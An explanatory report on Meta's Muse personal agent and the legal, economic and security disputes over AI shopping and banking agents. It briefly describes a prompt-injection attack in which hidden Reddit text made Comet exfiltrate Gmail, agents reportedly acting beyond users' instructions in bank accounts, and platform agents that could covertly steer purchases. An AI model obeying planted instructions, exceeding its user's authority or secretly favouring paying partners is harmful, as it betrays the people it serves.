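In the weeks before the launch, Meta's engineers found several flaws that could have let a program break out of its VM. At least one could have let an ordinary Muse user reach Meta's sensitive internal databases, according to *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026), which relied on internal posts and an anonymous Meta source. Several of the flaws were in the Linux software that Meta uses to run the VMs. Repairs began on 27 August and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some probably continued after the launch.

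Koebler's source called some of the fixes "half-baked" and said that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. That is one person's account of colleagues' opinions, and Koebler adds that a rush of security work before a big launch is not unusual. The internal posts are firmer evidence that the isolation between users, which the whole design depends on, needed urgent repair less than two weeks before the public got access.

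Outside researchers found more problems in September. Patrick Wardle, a Mac security specialist, showed that an attacker could take over a user's Muse account through the Mac app, but only after getting malicious code to run on that computer. Another researcher reported a flaw that could have exposed the emails and files in a user's VM. Meta rated this flaw at the middle of five severity levels and added a clearer safety warning to Muse, according to The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. Meta pays up to $300,000 for reports of the most serious flaws.

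Some messages that Meta employees received in November are harder to interpret. One man who had never discussed banking with Muse got a chat about fishing weather that ended with the balances of two bank accounts, which he feared belonged to someone else. Meta said the cases Reuters had collected were isolated incidents and that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, or details the model had made up. If Muse invented the balances, it didn't leak them, but it would still be an unreliable source of financial information. Nobody outside Meta has shown that the figures matched a real customer's accounts.

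### Subscriptions and fees from shops

Muse has a free tier and two paid plans, at $20 and $100 a month. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users and that subscriptions from heavy users help pay for computing. According to XenoSpectrum, Meta had not yet published the limits of each plan in late September. Without a token allowance, it is impossible to calculate a price per million tokens or compare the plans with Anthropic's prices.

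Zuckerberg expects to make money from shopping as well. In September he told developers that Meta would take "a small fee from transactions" (Azhar, 2026, *Your agent, whose interests?*). The merchant, not the user, would pay it. According to Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing*, Zuckerberg has suggested charging whenever Muse helps someone buy or sell something, or save money. Businesses that have signed up to work with Muse include Walmart, Best Buy, Sephora and the travel company Expedia.

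Meta hasn't announced a rate, but it says more than a quarter of Muse's users in the US and Canada had shopped with it by late October, with an average purchase above 200 dollars. If 2.5 million people each made one purchase of 200 dollars, a 1% fee on the 500 million dollars they spent would bring Meta 5 million, or 2 dollars per purchase. At the 4 cents a call worked out earlier for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, 2 dollars would pay for 50 calls. Meta's costs for its own model are probably lower, but it would still lose money on a free user who chats every day and rarely buys anything.

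Meta therefore has a reason to encourage shopping, and perhaps to look for other income. PYMNTS notes that few companies have tested such merchant commissions and that OpenAI closed its own Instant Checkout. Muse carries no advertising. Digiday describes a mild, hypothetical form of advertising in which Muse recommends one hotel on merit and lists a few sponsored alternatives underneath. An agency head it interviewed expected advertisers to want more. He said that if an agent presents only one choice, being that choice becomes critical to winning business.

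### Whose side the agent is on

Azeem Azhar, who writes a technology newsletter and uses an OpenClaw agent, sees the merchant's fee as a conflict of interest. He prefers to buy flights directly from the airline. If Expedia pays Meta for bookings and the airline doesn't, Meta earns more when Muse sends him to Expedia. Muse could do this without lying, by putting Expedia first or by ending its search once it had found an acceptable fare there.

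Sixteen months before Muse appeared, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) predicted in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that large internet companies would build agents with divided loyalties. They distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one side, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker, who deals with both. They also ask whose interests the intermediary serves and how far it sets the terms on which the two sides can deal. They define a "platform agent" as a go-between that a platform company controls and designs for its own benefit. An "agent advocate" represents only the user and would run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

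The paper predicts that platform agents will worsen four existing problems. An agent that knows a user as well as a close friend does could manipulate that person far more precisely than a targeted advertisement can. It could steer purchases towards the platform's own products or paying partners, while users gradually stopped checking for themselves. It could choose what news they see and how to present it. It could also enforce the company's rules, legitimate or not, by refusing tasks.

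Kapoor and colleagues also expect users to find it hard to switch agents, because a new one would have to learn their habits from the beginning. The technology analyst Ben Thompson sees this difficulty as a lasting competitive advantage for Muse, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Muse Could Be A Bigger Threat To OpenAI, Anthropic Than Expected*. He considers Muse the best personal agent he has tried, although its model isn't among the most advanced. Users can view, edit and delete what Muse remembers, but Meta's UK announcement doesn't mention moving those memories to another agent.

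Meta says users stay in control. They choose which apps to connect, approve every purchase, and can watch Muse use the web and take over at any point. Unlike the paper's platform agent, Muse has no advertising. The Confidential VM, if Meta releases it, would be another difference, since it would come close to the encrypted private cloud that Kapoor and colleagues recommend.

These controls help against an agent that exceeds its instructions, but less against one that follows them while favouring a partner, because the user sees the boots and the total but may never learn about the shop that Muse passed over. Encryption doesn't prevent this either, since a model trained to favour certain merchants would still do so inside a machine that Meta couldn't open. There is no public evidence that Muse steers purchases towards companies that pay Meta. Researchers could test for this by giving identical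 shopping requests to Muse and to an agent that earns no commission, then comparing the shops and prices.

Kapoor and colleagues want governments to fund open models and affordable computing power, so that small companies can build advocates without depending on a rival's model. They also want common technical standards for agents, a right for users to take their data elsewhere, and competition rules that stop platforms from shutting agents out. Those competition rules would also help platform agents, including Muse, which Amazon blocked in September.

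Critics could reply that many people will prefer the convenience of a big company's agent, and that small developers also have to make money. The paper concedes that a company could start with a loyal agent and later turn it into a platform agent, and that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI system is loyal to its user, whoever builds it. But it argues that there are many positions between the two extremes, and that moving some way towards the user is worthwhile even if perfect loyalty is out of reach. OpenClaw moves part of the way towards the user. Its users pay no hidden commission to its makers, but most still depend on a rented model, and setting it up takes more skill than downloading Muse.

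### What British regulators have asked of Meta

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law as well as competition law. CMA (2026) states that personal agents such as Muse must meet the same standards as any other product. Businesses have to treat customers fairly, act in good faith and not leave out key information. A commission that influenced Muse's recommendations without the user's knowledge could plausibly breach those duties, though the CMA hasn't accused Meta of this. According to Ashurst's *Free agent?*, the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law.

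Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said in LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant* that Meta had made its terms and conditions fairer after talks with the authority before the UK launch. She said the CMA now needed to examine how Muse works in practice. Even if the terms require honesty about fees, only tests of the running product can show whether its recommendations favour those who pay.

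The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates data protection in the UK. Its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) holds Meta responsible for complying with the law and reports that the company has agreed to a voluntary monitoring scheme that lets the ICO examine the technology and users' feedback as Muse develops.

Competition law could apply if a dominant company designed its agent to favour its own services or shut out rival agents. The law firm Greenberg Traurig lists this among the risks for businesses in Britain. A case against Meta would be harder to make over Muse than over its social networks, because personal agents are a new market with several competitors. But Azhar reports that more than 95% of Muse's users already use Facebook, so Meta started with a large audience that a new company would have had to build.

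Stricter rules may apply when an agent recommends financial products. The Legal 500 describes an assistant that begins by explaining a household's spending and later recommends loans. At that point its provider may be acting as a credit broker and need authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority, which looks at what an agent does. An update from Meta could therefore change which laws apply to Muse, even if the user's settings stayed the same.

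## May a website refuse a customer's agent? Amazon against Perplexity and Muse

A shopping agent also needs access to the shop's website. Amazon has tried to block two agents that its customers chose to use. It sued Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, and set up its website to block Meta's Muse. The lawsuit has not kept Comet out so far, because an appeals court decided in August 2026 that American hacking law probably doesn't apply to what Perplexity does. But the court didn't order Amazon to admit agents, and Amazon doesn't need a court's permission to block them.

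### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet runs on the user's computer, like Chrome or Safari, and has an optional agent called the Assistant. Suppose a user who is logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant for a pack of batteries. The browser fetches a page from Amazon. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as to click a particular button, and the browser carries it out. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, and the case came to depend on this detail.

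The dispute began with an earlier Perplexity product. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), wrote that in November 2024 Perplexity was using a few of its own Amazon accounts to buy goods for its customers, which could make returns difficult. According to Amazon, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep agents out of the store until the two companies settled terms. In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet working inside customers' accounts while presenting itself to the site as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that bypassed the block.

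Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Its complaint compared the company to an intruder who uses code instead of a lockpick, according to MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025).

### A ban that never took effect

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, which defines crimes but also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond its authorisation, obtained information from a protected computer, and thereby caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon also sued under a similar California law.

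On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction, an order meant to last until the case is decided. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data it had collected through Comet. As Search Engine Journal reported, Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". In her view, Perplexity needed permission from both the user and Amazon.

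She had a precedent for this in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in 2016. Power Ventures had logged in to Facebook with passwords that users had given it. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the case established that a platform can withdraw a third party's permission even if users consent, and that a company that carries on after a formal demand to stop breaks the CFAA.

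Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction before it was due to take effect on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### Who "accesses" Amazon

On 4 August three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the injunction. They found that Amazon would probably fail on the first element of its claim, access to a computer, so the question of authorisation hardly mattered. They reasoned that accessing a computer means entering it. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does so unlawfully, and that word covers people and companies. The Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person", so it can't be the one who enters. Perplexity doesn't enter either, because it only receives screenshots and sends instructions. The one who enters is therefore the user, who opens Amazon's website with the Assistant's help.

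The judges distinguished the Facebook case on its facts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says the court in 2016 had also focused on authorisation and assumed that there was access.

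The judges also took into account that the CFAA is a criminal law. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve doubts about the meaning of a criminal statute in favour of the accused. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon, a customer who switched on the Assistant might be guilty of helping, and the judges did not believe that Congress intended this. They rejected the California claim for the same reason as the federal one. They also considered Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued, for instance, that the Assistant might not find a customer the best price.

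At the hearing in June, Amazon's lawyer had argued that the user can't be acting alone, because the shopping stops if someone cuts the connection to Perplexity. The technology blog Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* replies that Perplexity could install a smaller model on the user's computer, and the agent would work without that connection. Amazon would be little happier with that arrangement. But the blog also points out that Perplexity can update Comet remotely, and that an agent provider could send a browser commands the user never asked for. The judges' test is fairly easy to apply, but the computer that contacts Amazon may not belong to whoever is directing the purchase.

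### What Amazon can still do

On 10 September the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request for the full court to reconsider, so Comet can still shop on Amazon, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in San Francisco. The appeal concerned only the temporary ban, and the judges assessed Amazon's chances of winning on the evidence so far.

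They also limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in the two hacking laws. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The professional network LinkedIn, for example, failed to stop a company called hiQ from copying public profiles when it relied on the CFAA, but later won $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

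Contract law works less directly against Comet, because it was the customers using it who accepted Amazon's terms. Amazon could close their accounts or even sue them, though suing its own customers would make little business sense. To reach Perplexity, Amazon might argue that the company induces customers to break their contracts or interferes with Amazon's servers. There is some precedent for suing the toolmaker. In a comment on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, recalls that Ticketmaster won a case in 2007 against RMG, which made software that ticket brokers used to buy up scarce seats.

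The ruling therefore moves some of the responsibility to the user. The hacking claim against Perplexity fails because the customer is the one who visits Amazon. A customer who uses an undisclosed agent may breach Amazon's terms even without knowing that they prohibit it.

Cooley warns that agents which don't go through the user's computer run a greater risk under the CFAA. Muse is one of them, because a machine in Meta's cloud contacts the shop. Meta could reply that the machine works for one user and follows that user's requests. Goldman mentions an older copyright case that might help, in which the cable company Cablevision stored television recordings on its own equipment. The court treated the customers who pressed the record button as the ones making the copies. No court has yet decided whether the same reasoning applies to an agent in the cloud.

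### The block on Muse

*Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported on 20 September, twelve days after Muse's launch, that Amazon had used a technical block against the agent. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from the sites Muse visits. According to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, Muse users who tried to shop there saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". The message relied on Amazon's contract with its customers, which the Ninth Circuit had left intact the month before.

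Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself, seems to capture and store customers' passwords, and can open account pages and order histories. Meta does store the passwords, although the model can't read them, and Amazon can't inspect the system that holds them.

In September Amazon was in talks with Meta and wouldn't comment on possible legal action, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

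Shopify, which supplies the software behind many online shops, took the opposite approach. Its chief executive, Tobias Lütke, announced that Muse would be able to pay at every Shopify store through Shopify's own checkout, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta’s viral AI agent can now book travel and shop for you*. Individual shopkeepers may not have chosen this. Search Engine Journal's *What Personal AI Agents Like Meta Muse And OpenAI Dots Mean* explains that, by default, Shopify manages AI sales channels on a shop's behalf and shares the shop's products with Meta unless the owner changes the setting.

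Shops that admit Muse also lose some information about their customers. When Muse buys through a connector, the order appears in the shop's records but the visit doesn't appear in its website statistics, so the shop can't see what the customer considered and rejected. A small shop may accept that in return for new customers. Amazon already has a huge number of customers, so it probably gains less from Muse.

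### Security or advertising

Amazon's security concerns have some basis. Comet is vulnerable to prompt injection, for instance from a malicious product description. The browser company Brave demonstrated such an attack by asking Comet to summarise a Reddit page that contained hidden instructions. The attack stole email from the user's Gmail account. Amazon also complained in Kaba's letter that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe.

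Educated Guesswork doubts that security concerns explain the lawsuit. All browsers have security flaws, but Amazon doesn't sue their makers, and thieves have easier ways to defraud shoppers, such as using stolen card numbers. The security argument didn't persuade the Ninth Circuit either. Still, one flaw in a popular agent could affect many accounts at once, and Amazon would have to deal with the disputed orders.

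The complaint about disguise is harder to judge. Browsers have long used one another's names, because some websites give unfamiliar browsers a worse version of the page. Chrome's identifying text includes the names Mozilla and Safari, and two smaller browsers, Vivaldi and Brave, often identify themselves as Chrome. Perplexity could therefore defend the label as normal practice. But if Amazon's account is accurate, Perplexity changed Comet within a day of being blocked, which that defence doesn't explain.

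Amazon also has money at stake. Sellers pay it to show their products near the top of search results, and an agent can skip those listings and rank everything by the user's own criteria. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to protect this income, saying that agents "don't have eyeballs" to see Amazon's advertising. Amazon also competes directly with Perplexity and Meta through its own agent, Buy for Me, which shops on other companies' websites. Amazon says that Buy for Me identifies itself and that brands can opt out, which is roughly what it demands of Meta. But an opt-out system lets Buy for Me shop on a site without asking the owner first, and Amazon objected when Meta didn't ask first.

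The same block protects both customers and advertising, so neither motive can be ruled out. But security alone doesn't justify a veto as broad as the one Amazon demanded. Its letter required Perplexity to identify its agent and to respect whatever Amazon then decided about it, so Amazon could shut out even an honest and secure agent that identified itself. Amazon's stated reasons would be much more convincing if it published its security requirements and admitted every agent that met them, including those that ignore sponsored products.

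### An economic argument about who should decide

Zhang and Xu ask who should decide whether an account holder may use a program, and they call the account holder's authority to use one a delegation right. This right is limited. The account holder must be able to withdraw the program's access, and the program acts in the account holder's name and may do only what the account holder could do by hand.

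The model has three parties: a user, an agent provider and a platform such as Amazon. Each first invests in something useful mainly in this relationship. The user learns to instruct and supervise the agent, the agent provider adapts it to the site, and the platform improves its logins and fraud checks. The model assumes that no contract can cover these investments in advance, because agents, websites and threats change too quickly. The parties bargain over the gains only after they have invested. Automation can also create risks, some of which fall on other people.

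The paper divides the gains by the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that gives each of the three parties the average amount it adds on joining, taken over every order in which they could join. An example with invented numbers shows why control matters.

Suppose an agent provider must spend 45 dollars to adapt its agent to a shop, and the user, the provider and the shop then gain 120 dollars in total. If the shop can refuse the agent, nobody gains anything unless all three take part, so each gets 40 dollars. The provider would lose 5 dollars, so it doesn't invest. Now suppose the shop may not refuse, and the user and provider could make 90 dollars without its cooperation. The formula gives them 55 dollars each and the shop 10, so the provider makes 10 dollars by investing. But the agent also causes 15 dollars of harm to other customers, and the provider has no reason to pay for a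 5-dollar safety measure that would prevent it.

Zhang and Xu's third option, certified delegation, protects an agent only if it meets standards that someone can check, such as limiting the data it collects and recording its actions. The shop may refuse any other agent.

| Who decides | Agent provider's share, before and after costs | What the agent provider does | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop | $40, −$5 | Doesn't invest | $0 |
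| The user | $55, $10 | Invests, skips the safety measure | $60 |
| The user, if the agent is certified | $55, $5 | Invests and pays for safety | $70 |

The paper reaches the same conclusions in general form. Letting platforms veto agents discourages users and agent providers from investing, while giving users an unconditional right to use agents leads to too little spending on safety. Certification can improve on both. The paper's simulations illustrate this, but they don't estimate what would happen in any real dispute. The paper also doesn't recommend one rule for every site. User control is more attractive where much of the value comes from the agent and the user's own effort, and where agents can get round a block anyway. Platform control is more attractive where other people's privacy or the safety of the whole system matters most. By that reasoning, an online shop should probably have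 less power to refuse agents than a social network, where an agent would also read what the user's friends have posted.

In the example, helping the user also cuts the shop's share from 40 dollars to 10, which gives it less reason to invest in the site. Certification works only if a test can identify safe agents. Nobody has a reliable defence against hidden instructions, so a certified agent could still be unsafe.

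It is unclear whether Comet would qualify. Zhang and Xu exclude agents that bypass security systems or override access controls, and Comet got round a block. But if every block counted as an access control, a platform could defeat the right by installing one. Someone other than the platform would have to judge which blocks are legitimate.

### How an agent can identify itself

A browser identifies itself to each website by sending a line of text called a user-agent string. Any program can send any string, so the string doesn't prove which program sent it. A separate string for Comet's agent would have let Amazon recognise and block it, but Perplexity declined to provide one.

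A signed request is much harder to fake. Under Web Bot Auth, a standard for signing requests, the agent provider creates two linked digital keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published one. Many agents now sign their requests or declare a name, but Muse does neither, according to *How to Detect Meta's Muse AI Agent Traffic* by Fingerprint, a company that sells bot-detection tools. A valid signature shows whose agent is visiting, but not that the customer wanted the purchase or that the agent is secure.

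Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, adapts signed requests to shopping. Visa vets the agents that take part. An approved agent sends the shop a signed message saying whether it is browsing or ready to pay, and can include information that helps the shop recognise a returning customer. Each signature is tied to one shop and expires quickly, so a thief can't reuse it elsewhere.

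Meta and Sierra, a company that makes AI for customer service, announced a broader system in October 2026, the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy. Under the design described in The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*, an agent visiting a company's website first finds out what services it offers. The agent can check whether a product is in stock as a guest, but for anything that needs an account, the customer signs in and chooses whether the agent may only read information or also make changes. The company decides whether the agent uses its ordinary web pages, a direct data connection or the company's own agent. The partners also plan to let both sides set limits on particular actions, and may add payments later.

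OpenAI, Visa and 33 other organisations have joined as design partners, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents*. PYMNTS found that only 23% of merchants can clearly identify traffic from AI, so most couldn't reliably apply a policy on agents even if they had one.

### Who would decide which agents get in

Under all of these systems, the site operator still makes the final decision on whether to admit an agent. With Poppy, the customer decides what the agent may do with an account, but the company sets the terms on which it deals with agents. If agents identified themselves, Amazon could block them more effectively, because it could refuse a named agent without having to guess which visitors are human. An agent provider therefore has a reason to keep its agent anonymous unless the shop has already agreed to admit it. Meta is itself in this position,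 since it is developing Poppy while Muse's browser visits other sites as though it were the customer.

Visa and the companies that screen web traffic could also become gatekeepers, because if shops admit only agents on an approved list, whoever keeps the list decides who can compete. OpenAI and Meta will have little trouble getting on it. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home could create a pair of cryptographic keys in minutes, but a shop would have no reason to trust an unknown name. An open list with published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this problem, though somebody would have to pay for the checks.

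A shop would be obliged to admit agents only if a law or contract limited its right to refuse those that meet the standard. Zhang and Xu propose such a limit, which would also give agents a reason to identify themselves. Without it, a customer whose agent Amazon refuses can shop by hand or buy from another store.

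## Banks and the agents that log in as their customers

Like Amazon, banks must decide whether to admit a customer's agent, but an agent inside a bank account could send away the customer's savings. In October and November 2026, several of the largest American banks tightened their rules on agents that log in with a customer's password, apparently in response to the launch of Meta's Muse. Bank shares came under pressure in September after Muse topped the app download charts, because investors feared that agents would move money out of low-interest accounts, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026).

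### Blocks and liability terms

The banks use two methods, and some banks use both. The first is to block agents from logging in or moving money. The second is a liability term, which doesn't stop an agent but makes the customer responsible, as far as the law allows, for what the agent does after logging in.

| Bank | Does it block outside agents? | Does it hold the customer responsible for an agent's acts? | Date in 2026 |
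|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Yes | Yes | Block confirmed 13 October; reports disagree about the terms |
| Citi | Yes, according to its public statement | Yes | Statement 16 October, terms November |
| Charles Schwab | Yes | No new term reported | 16 October |
| Morgan Stanley | Yes | No new term reported | 22 October |
| Bank of America | It restricts them | Yes, if the customer shared the password | October |
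| PNC | It will bar transactions it hasn't permitted | Yes | From 19 December |
| Wells Fargo | No, but it may block particular tools | Yes | From 24 November |

Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told analysts that the bank would not admit "just any outside agent". A spokeswoman confirmed that the bank doesn't let third parties log in with customers' credentials, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. The block is incomplete. Exame's *Bancos dos EUA restringem agentes de IA no acesso a contas* (2026) reports that Jeremy Barnum, the finance chief, said the bank stops such services when it can.

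Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, also rewrote its Digital Services Agreement to prohibit outside services from using a customer's login. If one does so anyway, the bank can treat its instructions as the customer's. *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (More) gives the agreement's effective date as 27 October, whereas a legal survey in the National Law Review (2026) gives 1 January 2027. Chase's website *Terms of use* allow an agent that identifies itself, labels its traffic and answers truthfully when asked whether it is human. However, any other agreement the customer has with the bank takes precedence over these terms, so an agent that the Digital Services Agreement excludes still may not use the account.

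Citi told reporters in October that agents may not log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there. But the section that Citi (2026) added to its user agreement in November only cautions customers against using outside agents, though the bank may cut one off without notice. For liability purposes, if a customer lets an agent in, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised, including mistakes and actions that contradict the customer's instructions. It also treats as authorised anything done by someone who later obtains the password from the agent. Citi's own AI tools are exempt.

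Secondary reports misclassify Wells Fargo more often than any other bank. The National Law Review counts four banks that block agents outright, but its table shows only three, with Wells Fargo as the exception. The fourth may be Bank of America, which PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* includes. In *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), Wells Fargo tells customers that it may treat an agent's requests as their own and may block certain tools, but it does not announce a general ban.

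Wells Fargo's terms include an unusual requirement that customers withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof that they did so and show it if the bank asks, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*. Customers remain responsible until they notify the bank. A spokesperson explained that customers can give and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see the change. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the information company Wolters Kluwer, asked what would happen if a customer could prove they had told the agent to stop but it carried on.

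Bank of America has told customers that they should never share a password with an AI tool and that they are responsible for any resulting activity. It is also restricting agents' access to accounts, and its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to give authorisation before any money leaves. PNC's new agreement prohibits agents from making transactions unless the bank specifically permits them, according to EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*. The agreement takes effect on 19 December, according to WPXI's *PNC moves to bar third-party AI agents from transacting on customer accounts* (2026).

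Morgan Stanley's block covers only part of its business. In June it disclosed that it was opening its platforms for managing employees' shares to agents built by the companies that use them. The agents use an approved connection, and InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* reports that the bank plans to offer this connection to all 3,400 corporate clients by next year.

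### Why a shared password looks like the customer

A bank gives online access to an account when the username, password and any extra code are correct, and it can't tell whether a person or a program entered them. An agent that logs in this way can do everything the customer can, with no lower limit of its own, and leaves no separate record of its actions, as the National Law Review explains. If the customer later disputes a payment, the bank's records may show an ordinary login and transfer.

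Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof such as a code sent to a phone, doesn't reliably distinguish an agent from a customer, because the customer can give the agent the code or let it read incoming messages. A bank can look for indirect signs of an agent, such as a connection from a data centre or unnaturally quick clicks. These signs are weaker when the agent works in a browser on the customer's own computer, as Comet does.

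Open banking replaces password sharing with a separate connection for each app. The customer approves the connection and chooses what to share, and the bank gives the app its own access token. The bank can then identify the app and restrict it to certain information. Cancelling the token ends that app's access without changing the customer's password.

PNC (2024) adopted this method for Plaid, a company that connects financial apps to bank accounts, so that customers no longer had to give their login details to third parties. In September 2026 Chase began adding a page to its mobile app where customers can see which apps are connected, choose the accounts each can use, set how long access lasts and remove a connection.

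These connections mostly let apps read information. An agent can see a JPMorgan customer's balance through Plaid, but it can't pay a bill, and the bank has given no date for allowing more. Schwab is developing a connection that would let outside agents check balances and do research but not move money. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that this limit comes from the permissions Schwab sets. The underlying standard, the Model Context Protocol, would also allow connections that make changes.

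Read-only access still carries a privacy risk, since a list of payments can show where someone lives and which doctor they see. But an attacker who takes over a read-only agent can't use that connection to empty the account. A bank could also allow limited payments, such as up to $200 to people the customer has already approved, or accept signed payment mandates.

### What the banks observed

On 22 October Axios reported that banks had detected outside agents working inside customers' accounts. Many of the customers had given the agents their passwords. Some agents had also contacted the banks' call centres, and some seemed to act beyond their users' instructions. Unnamed people in the industry described these incidents but did not say how often each had happened.

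Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money, and IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* concluded that the reports did not establish widespread losses or unauthorised transfers. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, put the number of blocked attempts in the "tens and twenties" each week. He receives a daily report and considers the number small, according to Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report claims unvetted AI agents*.

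A bank can't easily tell whether an agent has gone beyond its instructions. It sees a transfer to a savings account, but not the message in which the customer told the agent to "make my money work harder". A banking industry source cautioned in the Gulf News report that such activity isn't automatically unauthorised if the customer shared the login voluntarily. But some agents appeared to have entered accounts without permission, an Axios reporter told CBS News, according to The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026).

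The banks acted before there was public evidence of large losses, but that may still be sensible. Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told Wired that most people don't know what agents are, let alone use them, but that it was reasonable for banks to act now.

### A $2,000 payment to the wrong person

Suppose a Citi customer has given her agent her password and asks it to pay $2,000 to her builder, Daniel Reed. Her saved payees include two people with that name, and the agent pays the wrong one, a former flatmate. She notices the next morning, and the flatmate doesn't answer her messages.

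Under Citi's terms, the payment counts as authorised because the customer gave the agent access to her account. The terms make her responsible for the agent's mistake and disclaim any duty for Citi to investigate whether the agent followed her instructions, except where applicable law provides otherwise. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) points out that a bank's warning doesn't automatically override federal consumer protections.

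The main protection is Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. The Act forbids agreements that waive the rights it gives consumers. Regulation E limits a customer's losses from an unauthorised transfer, meaning one that someone else started without actual authority and that brought the customer no benefit. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it an "access device", unless the customer had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorised. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026) includes a username and password in its definition of an access device.

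If the customer had given her password to a human assistant who paid the wrong Daniel Reed, she would bear the loss. The official interpretation of Regulation E makes a customer fully liable even when the assistant exceeds the authority the customer gave.

The reasoning is less certain for an AI agent. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. The bank could argue that the agent is only a tool, so the customer started the transfer herself. The Ninth Circuit reasoned this way about Comet, though it was interpreting a hacking law. The bank could instead treat the agent provider as the person who started the transfer. If the customer had stored her password with the provider, the exception for shared passwords would probably apply.

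If she replied that the exception covers only people and that she gave no person her password, she would undermine her own claim, because a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the customer starts it. To win, she would probably have to show that the agent provider made the transfer without her authority and that she had not given the provider her password. In this example she would most likely lose the 2,000 dollars, however a court classified the agent. She could also report the payment as an incorrect transfer, another kind of error under Regulation E, but that is unlikely to help if the bank paid exactly the account the agent selected.

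The outcome is harder to predict if the agent reads an email containing hidden instructions and sends the 2,000 dollars to a thief. The official interpretation of Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it got the access device through fraud. The customer could argue that the thief gained the use of her password by deceiving her agent. The bank could answer that the agent made the payment, using a password she had willingly supplied. Regulation E was not written with this situation in mind, and the answer may depend on whether a court looks at who held the password or who caused the payment.

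Her case is much stronger if the thief steals the password from the agent provider and logs in directly. She never gave the thief access, so Citi's term making her responsible for leaked credentials probably conflicts with Regulation E. Even if she had been careless, she would lose at most 50 dollars if she told the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and up to 500 dollars if she took longer. She could lose more if she failed to report the transfer within 60 days of receiving her statement.

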